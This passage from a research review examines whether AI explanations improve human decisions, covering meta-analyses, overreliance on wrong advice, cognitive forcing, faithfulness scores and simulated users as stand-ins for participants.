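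Suppose a lender's staff decide 1,000 applications, with a spread of 10 percentage points in accuracy. Adding explanations to an AI's advice would lead to about 9 more correct decisions. Giving staff both advice and explanations instead of no help would lead to about 52 more. Most of the benefit clearly comes from the advice, but subtracting one figure from the other would not give its exact effect because the figures come from partly different experiments.

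An effect of 0.09 is too small for most single experiments to detect. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 50 per group, a non-significant result is likely whether the true effect is 0.09 or zero.

### Did weaker studies raise the average?

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with RoB 2, a standard checklist for randomised trials. It covers assignment to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of results and selective reporting. The most common problem was that researchers reported too little about how they had assigned participants to groups. Some had also excluded eligible participants after assigning them.

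| Risk of bias | Studies with this rating | SMD compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

These effects differed significantly (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag concludes that the real contribution of explanations is probably even smaller than 0.09.

That conclusion is reasonable, but four high-risk studies are not much evidence for a trend. The trend also did not appear in the comparison with no help, where the effect was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. The interval now includes zero, but this matters little because the estimate fell only from 0.09 to 0.07.

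The "low" rating was also fairly lenient. Haag rated a study low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan, because preregistration is uncommon in many of these fields. Even so, the low-risk studies are the best available guide. Their interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. With a spread of 10 points, the upper end is a gain of 1.4 points, so these studies fit poorly with a much larger average gain.

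Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which could distort the average. Small published studies would then often show better results than large ones, but Haag found no sign of this pattern.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for example-based explanations (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions was significant. This does not show that they are the best type, because the intervals for the other two also include 0.11 and the three types did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49).

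The figure for counterfactuals is also hard to interpret, because Haag put *anchors* in the same category. A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would alter the AI's output, whereas an anchor is a rule that settles the output whatever the other inputs are.

Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task. For example, a counterfactual makes people think through a hypothetical case, which may help them explore a problem but slow them down when they only need to sort items quickly. The meta-analysis did not test this idea.

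### Which experiments the average leaves out

Haag found 235 articles that measured people's performance in an experiment with one of these types of explanation, and excluded 208 of them.

| Reason for exclusion | Articles |
|---|---|
| No control group with either no help or advice alone | 82 |
| Unsuitable design, such as a within-subject comparison | 47 |
| Decisions could not be scored as right or wrong | 37 |
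| No explanation during the task itself | 19 |
| People predicted the AI's output instead of deciding for themselves | 15 |
| Spread of scores not available | 8 |

Most of these exclusions make sense, because averaging results is only useful if the experiments measured similar things. But they limit the average to the accuracy of people who choose between answers while an explanation is on the screen.

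The taxi game would not qualify, because it had a within-subject design and was scored in points. Experiments in which people study explanations and then play without them would not qualify either, although they produced some of the clearest gains described earlier. Forward simulation is also missing, so 0.09 is a poor guide to whether explanations help a developer predict what an AI system will do.

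### Rules that did not help people judge strangers

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half predicted whether a person had a high income, using 12 facts such as education and working hours. The other half predicted whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, using six facts such as age and number of earlier offences.

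For each task, 50 people worked without the AI, 50 saw its prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor explanation. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 50 more and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right about 84% of the time when predicting income and 69% when predicting reoffending.

On the income task, people were significantly more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it. Adding the anchor explanation made no significant difference to accuracy on either task (p = 0.28 for income and above 0.75 for reoffending). It also did not change how often people followed the AI, or noticeably slow them down. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help did better than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

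Alufaisan and colleagues stress that studies need a group that gets AI advice without explanations. In their income-prediction task, people who got advice with explanations scored about 9 points higher than people without AI, but people who got only the advice also scored 6 points higher.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than "no significant difference" may suggest. For income, Schemmer and colleagues list averages of 70% with advice and 73% with explanations. This 3-point gain is larger than the average effect in either meta-analysis, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 points.

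Schemmer and colleagues' figures for reoffending are 64% with advice and 60% with explanations. That drop would be significant on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the original p-value of above 0.75. They had to read some of their figures off charts, so they may have misread one. Without this result, their average of 0.07 would be roughly 0.15.

### Heatmaps that helped factory workers

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested explanations at a Siemens factory in Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). Workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Everyone saw a quality score from the AI and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the board looked abnormal.

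The researchers preregistered the study and analysed results from 48 workers, who averaged almost 14 years of experience. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the percentage of faultless boards that workers approved and the percentage of defective boards that they rejected. Someone who approved every board would score only 50%.

The 26 workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3% accuracy, and the 22 without them averaged 88.6%. The 7.7-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 12. The median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps, but the average error rate was only about three times lower, at 3.7% compared with 11.4%. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board.

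Most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. The AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards. The published averages imply that workers without heatmaps wrongly overruled it on about 13 of those boards, while workers with heatmaps did so on about 3.

The researchers excluded eight workers under rules they had set in advance, including five in the group without heatmaps who ran out of time. With all eight included, the difference was slightly larger, at 8.1 points.

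The effect is an SMD of about 1.0, roughly 11 times the average in Haag's meta-analysis, which does not include this study. Senoner and colleagues ran two more experiments. The effect was about 0.5 for 113 American radiologists looking for lung lesions and about 0.4 for online participants inspecting the same circuit boards. Adding all three experiments to the meta-analysis with average weight would raise its average only from 0.09 to about 0.11.

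### Expertise, the task or the chance to check?

The table compares average accuracy in all five experiments. The last three rows give balanced accuracy. The first two give plain accuracy, which is comparable because each possible answer was correct half the time.

| Task and participants | No AI | Advice only | Advice with explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, online participants | 64% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
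| Reoffending, online participants | 64% | 64% | 60% | 69% |
| Circuit boards, factory workers | – | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| Circuit boards, online participants | 72% | 81% | 88% | 96% |
| Lung lesions, radiologists | – | 79% | 84% | 82% |

Expertise seems to explain less than Senoner and colleagues expected. They criticise earlier studies for testing laypeople on simplified tasks, but laypeople also benefited from heatmaps in their own circuit-board study. Experience made people better at the job, but heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for online participants and 7.7 points for factory workers, and the difference between those gains could easily be chance. The SMDs differ more, at about 0.4 and 1.0, mainly because the online participants' scores were more spread out.

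Experts do not always benefit from explanations either. In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, included in Haag's pool, explanations did not consistently improve diagnoses of neurological disorders, even among participants with medical backgrounds.

The *task* clearly differed, since people looked for something visible in one study and guessed facts about a stranger's life in the other. But explanations don't help on every image task. When Nguyen and colleagues, also in Haag's pool, had people classify photographs of dogs and everyday objects, explanations sometimes made them less accurate than advice alone.

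The benefit of explanations may also depend on how much more accurate the AI is than its users. If an explanation mainly persuades people to follow the advice, it will raise accuracy most when the AI is much better than they are. For predicting reoffending, there was little to gain, because always following the advice would have added only about 5 points. For predicting income, people with advice alone were 14 points behind the AI, about as far behind as the online participants inspecting circuit boards. Explanations added 3 points for income and 6.3 for circuit boards, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the gains differed.

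The remaining explanation, *checkability*, fits the pattern best. A worker who sees a bright patch on the heatmap can compare that part of the board with the faultless one and see whether a component is missing. An anchor might show that the AI predicted reoffending because of a defendant's earlier offences, but the user can't check from anything on the screen whether he will reoffend.

The radiologists had less to check against, because healthy chests vary too much for a single reference picture. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 4.7 points. This gain came from fewer false alarms, since the radiologists found 90.4% of lesions with or without heatmaps. They corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps (51% against 58%), whereas online participants with the reference board corrected more (79% against 66%). But the AI was wrong about only five images in each task, so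 a few unusual pictures could have produced this contrast.

None of these experiments varied only how easily people could check the AI's advice. A direct test would keep the circuit boards and heatmaps the same but remove the picture of a faultless board from half the participants' screens. Each half would include a group that got the advice without heatmaps. If heatmaps help because they let people check the advice, they should help much less without the picture. If they help just as much, people may be benefiting simply from being told where to look.

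## When do explanations lead people to follow wrong advice?

Explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice when they make an AI more convincing without helping people check its answers. A 2020 study showed this effect when the AI was about as accurate as its users. In 2026 experiments, explanations changed how often people followed wrong advice by only a few percentage points, and the differences could be due to chance.

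### A better score can hide more overreliance

*Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. People show *appropriate reliance* if they can tell right advice from wrong and follow only the right advice, a definition that Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work.

Suppose people make 100 choices between two options, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

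| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Correct answers | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

People now follow 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and they score no better than if they had copied the AI every time. Researchers who measured only accuracy would still consider this a small success.

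The score rises only because the AI is usually right. If the AI were right on 60 of the 100 choices, the same habits would lower the score from 71 to 65. If it were right on 75, the score would not change.

People who give the same wrong answer as an AI would sometimes have given it anyway. On questions with two possible answers, someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would agree with a wrong AI about 30% of the time without seeing its advice. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and count how often people switch. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this.

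Following wrong advice can also be reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. If someone follows 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong, she has overrelied 20 times when judged by outcomes. Her strategy may still have been sensible if she would get only 70 right alone and can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

### When explanations make all advice more persuasive

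In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations in earlier studies had improved people's decisions only where the AI alone did better than both the people and the human-AI team. In such cases, as in the earlier X-ray example, people can score higher just by following the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

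It makes sense that accuracy did not improve. When a person and an equally accurate AI disagree about a two-way choice, each is right half the time on average. Siding with the AI more often therefore does not improve accuracy unless people do so mainly when the AI is right.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article, describes a similar result among people evaluating innovations. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written rationale made them comply more often without improving the outcome.

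In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why this happens. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and measured how often people changed their answers after seeing an AI's advice. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

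On average, people switched from a right answer to follow wrong advice 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to follow right advice 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Based on the published correlations, people who saw explanations each made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones than people who didn't. Neither difference was significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in harmful switches runs from about −0.1 to 0.7.

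The abstract states with more certainty that explanations foster overreliance through trust and a shift of responsibility. This conclusion comes from a statistical model of questionnaire answers. People who found the AI transparent tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible for the result, and people with these attitudes made more harmful switches. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the attitudes. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent because they had followed it.

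### Making people decide first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves, for example by asking for their answer before showing them the AI's. People followed wrong advice significantly less often with cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown explanations.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it.

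Cognitive forcing also worked best for people with a high *Need for Cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. The people who most need prompting to think may therefore benefit least. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low Need for Cognition. But they showed the AI's advice straight away, so their result doesn't contradict the finding on cognitive forcing.

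In the alien-medicine experiment described earlier, people also followed bad advice less often when they had to answer first.

Still, asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Cau and Spano cite warnings from several studies that people who answer first may improve only because they agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the remedies that improved appropriate reliance, while showing similar examples, feature attributions or the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

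### Making advice cheaper to check

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Another approach is to make checking easier, so that people choose to do it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI. They reject the idea that overreliance is an inevitable feature of human thinking.

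Suppose a right answer earns 20p and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who follows it without checking earns 16p on average. If checking catches every error, it adds 4p on average. A check that takes a minute isn't worthwhile if they value a minute at 6p. An explanation that cuts the check to 20 seconds lowers its cost to 2p, which makes checking worthwhile. Raising the reward to 50p would make even the one-minute check worthwhile, because catching the errors would then add 10p.

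Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake, and in some conditions explanations reduced it. Mazes suit this approach unusually well because tracing a proposed route is much easier than finding one.

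Fok and Weld go further, arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer, and that knowing how the AI reasoned is not enough. They think that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which limits what better explanation methods can achieve. Their claim covers only decision making, not other uses of explanations such as finding faults in a model.

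They compare this to how groups agree on problems with a demonstrable answer. Someone who has solved a puzzle can convince the others by showing that the solution works. The factory experiment in the previous section also fits the theory, because workers could check the heatmaps against a faultless board.

### Gains where people could not verify the answer

Two recent experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications without AI, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, these explanations also led people to rely on it more and reduced their mental effort. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy.

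Someone reviewing a loan application cannot verify whether the applicant will repay, but a counterfactual explanation might still help them partly check the AI's advice. If a tiny change in income would reverse the AI's decision, the case was close and the advice deserves more doubt.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices. They randomly assigned each person to see an ordinary counterfactual, an *interval counterfactual*, a feature attribution or no explanation. An ordinary counterfactual might be that the AI's estimate would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square metres instead of 110. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, in place of the 95.

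In the first 20 rounds, people saw the AI's estimate before making their own. Those given interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation did not significantly reduce errors, but the three kinds also did not differ significantly from each other.

Later, participants chose whether they or the AI should estimate the price of each house. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when all the house's details were visible. People generally made larger errors when they made the estimate themselves, so the AI was probably the better choice. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether people would have relied less on a worse one. The interval group was also no better at predicting the AI's estimates, so its greater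 reliance doesn't seem to have come from knowing how the AI worked.

### Checking a language model's explanation against evidence

A language model can write an explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. The explanation may still help if it tells people where to look.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

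One claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as people had spent building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- One group saw only the verdict and the certainty figure.
- Another saw an explanation of the verdict, which pointed out that the claim distorted a quotation and that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years.
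- The last group saw an explanation of the model's *uncertainty*, which listed phrases from the documents that had raised or lowered its certainty.

People followed wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant, but with about 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

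People who were given explanations read less but did not clearly make more mistakes. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Several participants said they noticed errors when an explanation did not match the document it cited. Opinions of the uncertainty explanations were mixed, and one participant found some of them contradictory.

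Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to the evidence kept overreliance down. In earlier studies that they cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources, while almost everyone in this experiment opened at least some documents, which were on the same screen. In an early trial version, people were so absorbed in the evidence that they often ignored the AI, and the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to it. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the same experiment, so it does not count as a second result.)

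People can also check an explanation against what they know. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. For each question, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer.

One team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, which the other agent had also given. Here the explanation was easy to check, because boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7.

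Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82% afterwards. When they started with a right answer, they gave it up for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. That figure understates overreliance because it leaves out questions on which teams didn't start with a right answer. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then took an AI answer 96% of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases.

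Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They were also more likely to trust explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the question's wording. But the best predictors of a correct AI answer included whether the explanation showed that the agent had understood the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. Only citing evidence was among the best predictors of both trust and correctness.

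In the study by Gor and colleagues, agreement between answers could mislead people more than any explanation. If one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one in more than 10% of cases. The researchers did not assign explanations at random or include a condition without them, so these patterns don't prove that better citations caused better decisions.

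### Warning people that the AI may be biased

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation that could not help anyone check a recommendation. The researchers asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole, using profiles based on real criminal records. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

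Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. People agreed with 59% of recommendations without the charts and 57% with them, which was not a significant difference. They rated the version with charts as less usable (65 out of 100, compared with 73).

The title refers to a different result, the average gap between a person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. This gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. But chance alone can produce such a gap, and it tends to be smaller when people make more decisions. Someone with no bias who judges four Black and four white candidates could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points.

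At 60% accuracy, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points for 8, 16 and 32 decisions, which is close to what Daish and colleagues found. They had concluded from a simulation that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but these figures suggest otherwise. A fair test would use the same number of decisions in every condition.

### Which conditions recur?

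The table shows how often people followed right and wrong advice in the fact-checking and parole experiments. The parole figures are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and agreement.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, no explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Fact-checking, verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Fact-checking, uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
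| Parole, advice only | 68% | 49% |
| Parole, advice with bias chart | 66% | 47% |

People accepted slightly more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, when they saw the explanation of the verdict, and slightly less of both with the other two explanations. These changes are small enough to be chance, but Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern. Such explanations affect people's willingness to follow the AI more than their ability to spot its mistakes. Whether that helps or harms depends mostly on how often the AI is right.

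Appropriate reliance improves when people follow more right advice or reject more wrong advice, as long as the gain in one is larger than any loss in the other. This happened when online participants inspected circuit boards using heatmaps they could easily check. The maze studies also suggest that explanations work better when checking is easy and worth the effort.

Explanations seem most likely to lead people to follow wrong advice when people have nothing to check them against, or when the explanations have features that people associate with good answers, such as quotations. Time pressure adds to the risk because it makes checking harder. Explanations that cite specific evidence look like the best option for language models, but only if people can see that evidence and have a reason to read it.

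The AI was wrong half the time in the car-price, fact-checking and parole experiments. This gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but it may make participants unusually wary. People have little reason to keep checking an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases, so they may miss a larger share of its mistakes. Testing this would take many more decisions, because a participant who judged 100 cases would see only about two wrong recommendations.

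## Can computed scores or simulated users replace human participants?

Computed scores and simulated users can't yet replace human participants, but they can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. A score can be evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands the explanation. Simulated users have often ranked explanations in roughly the same order as people did, but mostly in studies whose human results were already known.

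### Faithfulness scores

One of the most widely used computed scores measures *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. Nobody knows the right explanation of a complex model, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. If those parts drove the output, it should change a lot.

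In the earlier example of the invented lender, the refused applicant scored 60 points and needed 90. The test can't delete the applicant's income, so it uses the average applicant's income instead.

| Input that the explanation ranks first | Her score with the average value instead | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84 | +24 |
| Debt | 75 | +15 |
| Years in the job | 55 | −5 |

An explanation that gives income as the main reason for the refusal scores highest on this test. One that gives her six years in the job scores lowest, because replacing that input moves her further from a loan.

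A computer can run this test on thousands of explanations, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. The test also checks for an important fault, unfaithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a developer who uses an explanation to find out why a model made a mistake. If the explanation is unfaithful, the developer may fix the wrong thing.

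But the explanation would get the same score if it were in a language the applicant can't read.

Tests that remove inputs can also give misleading results. If a test deletes the main words from a sentence, the model's output may change because the remaining text is unusual rather than because information is missing.

### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which three faithfulness tests each prefer a different explanation. A model with four inputs gives an output of 20. Removing only input 1 lowers the output by 12, and removing only input 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Each of the three explanations scores all four inputs but ranks a different pair highest.

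| Top two inputs | Error in predicting the four single drops (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are gone (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

This can happen because one input can make up for the loss of another. Removing input 3 or input 4 alone has little effect, but removing both causes a 19-point drop.

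None of the three tests is wrong. "These inputs were enough to produce the output" and "the output depended on these inputs" are different claims, and an explanation can be right about only one of them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on the claim being made and how people will use the explanation.

The same problem occurs with real methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work in which one test's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest. It recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree. Otherwise, researchers could pick the test that favours their own method.

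### Do more correct explanations help people?

The preregistered experiment *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, published in March 2026, tested the assumption behind these scores. Its 200 participants looked at jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Most of each line was random, but one stretch contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). A heatmap marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used.

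A fully correct heatmap marked the right stretch but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out the rule. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. They could set these levels exactly because they used a rule they had written instead of a real AI. Participants were randomly assigned to groups and had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

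| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. The researchers counted a difference of 10 points or more as meaningful, and found none between 55% and 70%.

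They suggest that correctness matters only above a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. A simpler explanation is that the 70% group's accuracy was only 4.4 points above guessing, so a further drop of 10 points was hardly possible.

Either way, a method that raised correctness from 55% to 70% would have looked like a large improvement but made almost no difference to these users. These percentages don't apply to other scores, because the experiment measured correctness as overlap with a known answer, not as the effect of removing inputs.

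Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed close to chance. Eleven of those 23 could not correctly describe the rule, perhaps because it was hard to put into words. Since everyone in the experiment saw a heatmap, it can't show whether poor heatmaps distracted people or just failed to help.

### Training a model to take the test

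Faithfulness scores also don't depend on what people want to do with an explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a separate model to take the participant's place. This model receives the information a participant would, such as a loan applicant's details and SHAP scores, and learns from examples to answer the study's questions. If it can't learn to answer them, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

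Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on several tasks. For one task, forward simulation of a classifier, they took the human results from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In another, 20 people per group judged whether increasing one input would increase the model's output.

| Task | Explanation | Stand-in correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 89% | 71% |
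| Predict the output | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 60% | 49% |
| Predict the effect of a change | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |

LIME ranked first with both simulated users and people. But SHAP seems to have misled people on the second task, where the confidence interval for their accuracy (35% to 48%) is below 50%. They may have assumed that increasing an input with a positive SHAP score would increase the output, which isn't necessarily true. A simulated user that gets feedback on a thousand examples learns to ignore a misleading clue, so researchers can't tell from its results that people will follow the clue.

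As with game agents, the explanation must not give away the answer, though Hase and Bansal say many do. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by showing explanations only during practice, when participants could also edit texts and see how a classifier responded. In the test that followed, participants did slightly better than guessing, and those who had seen explanations did no better than the rest. This was true even for a simple linear model, a type researchers often consider understandable without explanation.

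### CoAX: simulating people's mistakes

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to reproduce how people reason, including their mistakes. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. The students saw five facts about each wine. In some rounds, they also saw bars showing how important each fact was, or signed bars showing which answer each fact supported.

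With signed bars, all the students did roughly the same thing, adding up the bars on each side. With unsigned bars, some students recalled wines with similar values for the most important facts, while others looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the values. A few found the unsigned bars confusing and stopped using them.

The researchers turned these strategies into small programs with imperfect memories. In most of them, the program compares a new case with the cases it remembers and gives each one a weight:

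weight = *e*^(−*α* × difference from the new case) ÷ √(time since it saw the remembered case)

The setting *α* controls how much differences matter and varies between simulated people. A case seen four times as long ago gets half the weight, and the program drops very old cases. If the high-quality wines in memory have a total weight of 0.6 and the low-quality ones 0.2, the program answers "high" with a probability of 75%.

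Rawshan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 335 people, excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each person worked with data on wine, incomes or forests, and saw signed bars, unsigned bars or neither. Those who practised with bars took the test both with and without them. The table shows the percentage of the AI's decisions that people and the simulation predicted correctly.

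| | Income: people | Income: CoAX | Forest: people | Forest: CoAX | Wine: people | Wine: CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars, visible | 86 | 79 | 95 | 96 | 84 | 81 |
| Signed bars, now hidden | 80 | 73 | 57 | 56 | 67 | 68 |
| Unsigned bars, visible | 80 | 77 | 62 | 65 | 65 | 66 |
| Unsigned bars, now hidden | 74 | 69 | 59 | 58 | 69 | 69 |
| No bars at any time | 68 | 61 | 58 | 56 | 61 | 65 |

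The simulation was never more than 8 points off and put the conditions in almost the same order as people did. For the income data, Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the two sets of averages. However, CoAX scored too low in all five income conditions, which the correlation does not show because a constant gap does not affect it.

A bigger problem is that the researchers had adjusted CoAX to these same participants. They worked out which strategy and settings best matched each person's answers, then created simulated people with the same mix. The close match shows that CoAX can describe the results, but not that it could have predicted them. CoAX may also have more adjustable settings than it needs. When signed bars were visible, two of three simpler models fitted people's answers better than CoAX on a measure that penalises extra settings.

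CoAX is more useful for finding out why an explanation fails. With unsigned bars, 22% to 35% of sessions best matched a strategy that ignored the bars, so a designer might start by teaching people how to read them. The high scores with signed bars are also less impressive because people were adding up the bars to get the answer. In the forest task, their accuracy fell from 95% to 57% when the bars disappeared, no better than the accuracy of people who had never seen any.

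Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to predict the results of experiments they had not run on people. For example, it predicts that people without explanations will do worse as the number of facts increases, while people with signed bars will not. They treat these predictions as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real user studies. Testing a few of the predictions on people would be a much better check of CoAX than its fit to old data.

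### Language models as participants

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) replaced human participants with 14 multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text. The models did adapted versions of tasks from five earlier human studies. Agreement ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical order.

| Task | Human result to reproduce | Average agreement |
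|---|---|---|
| Improve a diabetes classifier by choosing its training data | Best with data summaries and model explanations together, then data summaries alone, then model explanations alone | 0.57 |
| Learn a rule from examples | 64% correct with counterfactuals, 61% with causal explanations, 59% with neither | 0.71 |
| Judge whether someone has a high income | Best with similar cases, then without AI, then with feature attributions | 0.67 |
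| Say whether they would follow advice on getting a loan | Less willing if the advice required bigger changes | 0.51 |
| Say whether they would see a recommended film | Order of six explanations by interest in the film | 0.76 |

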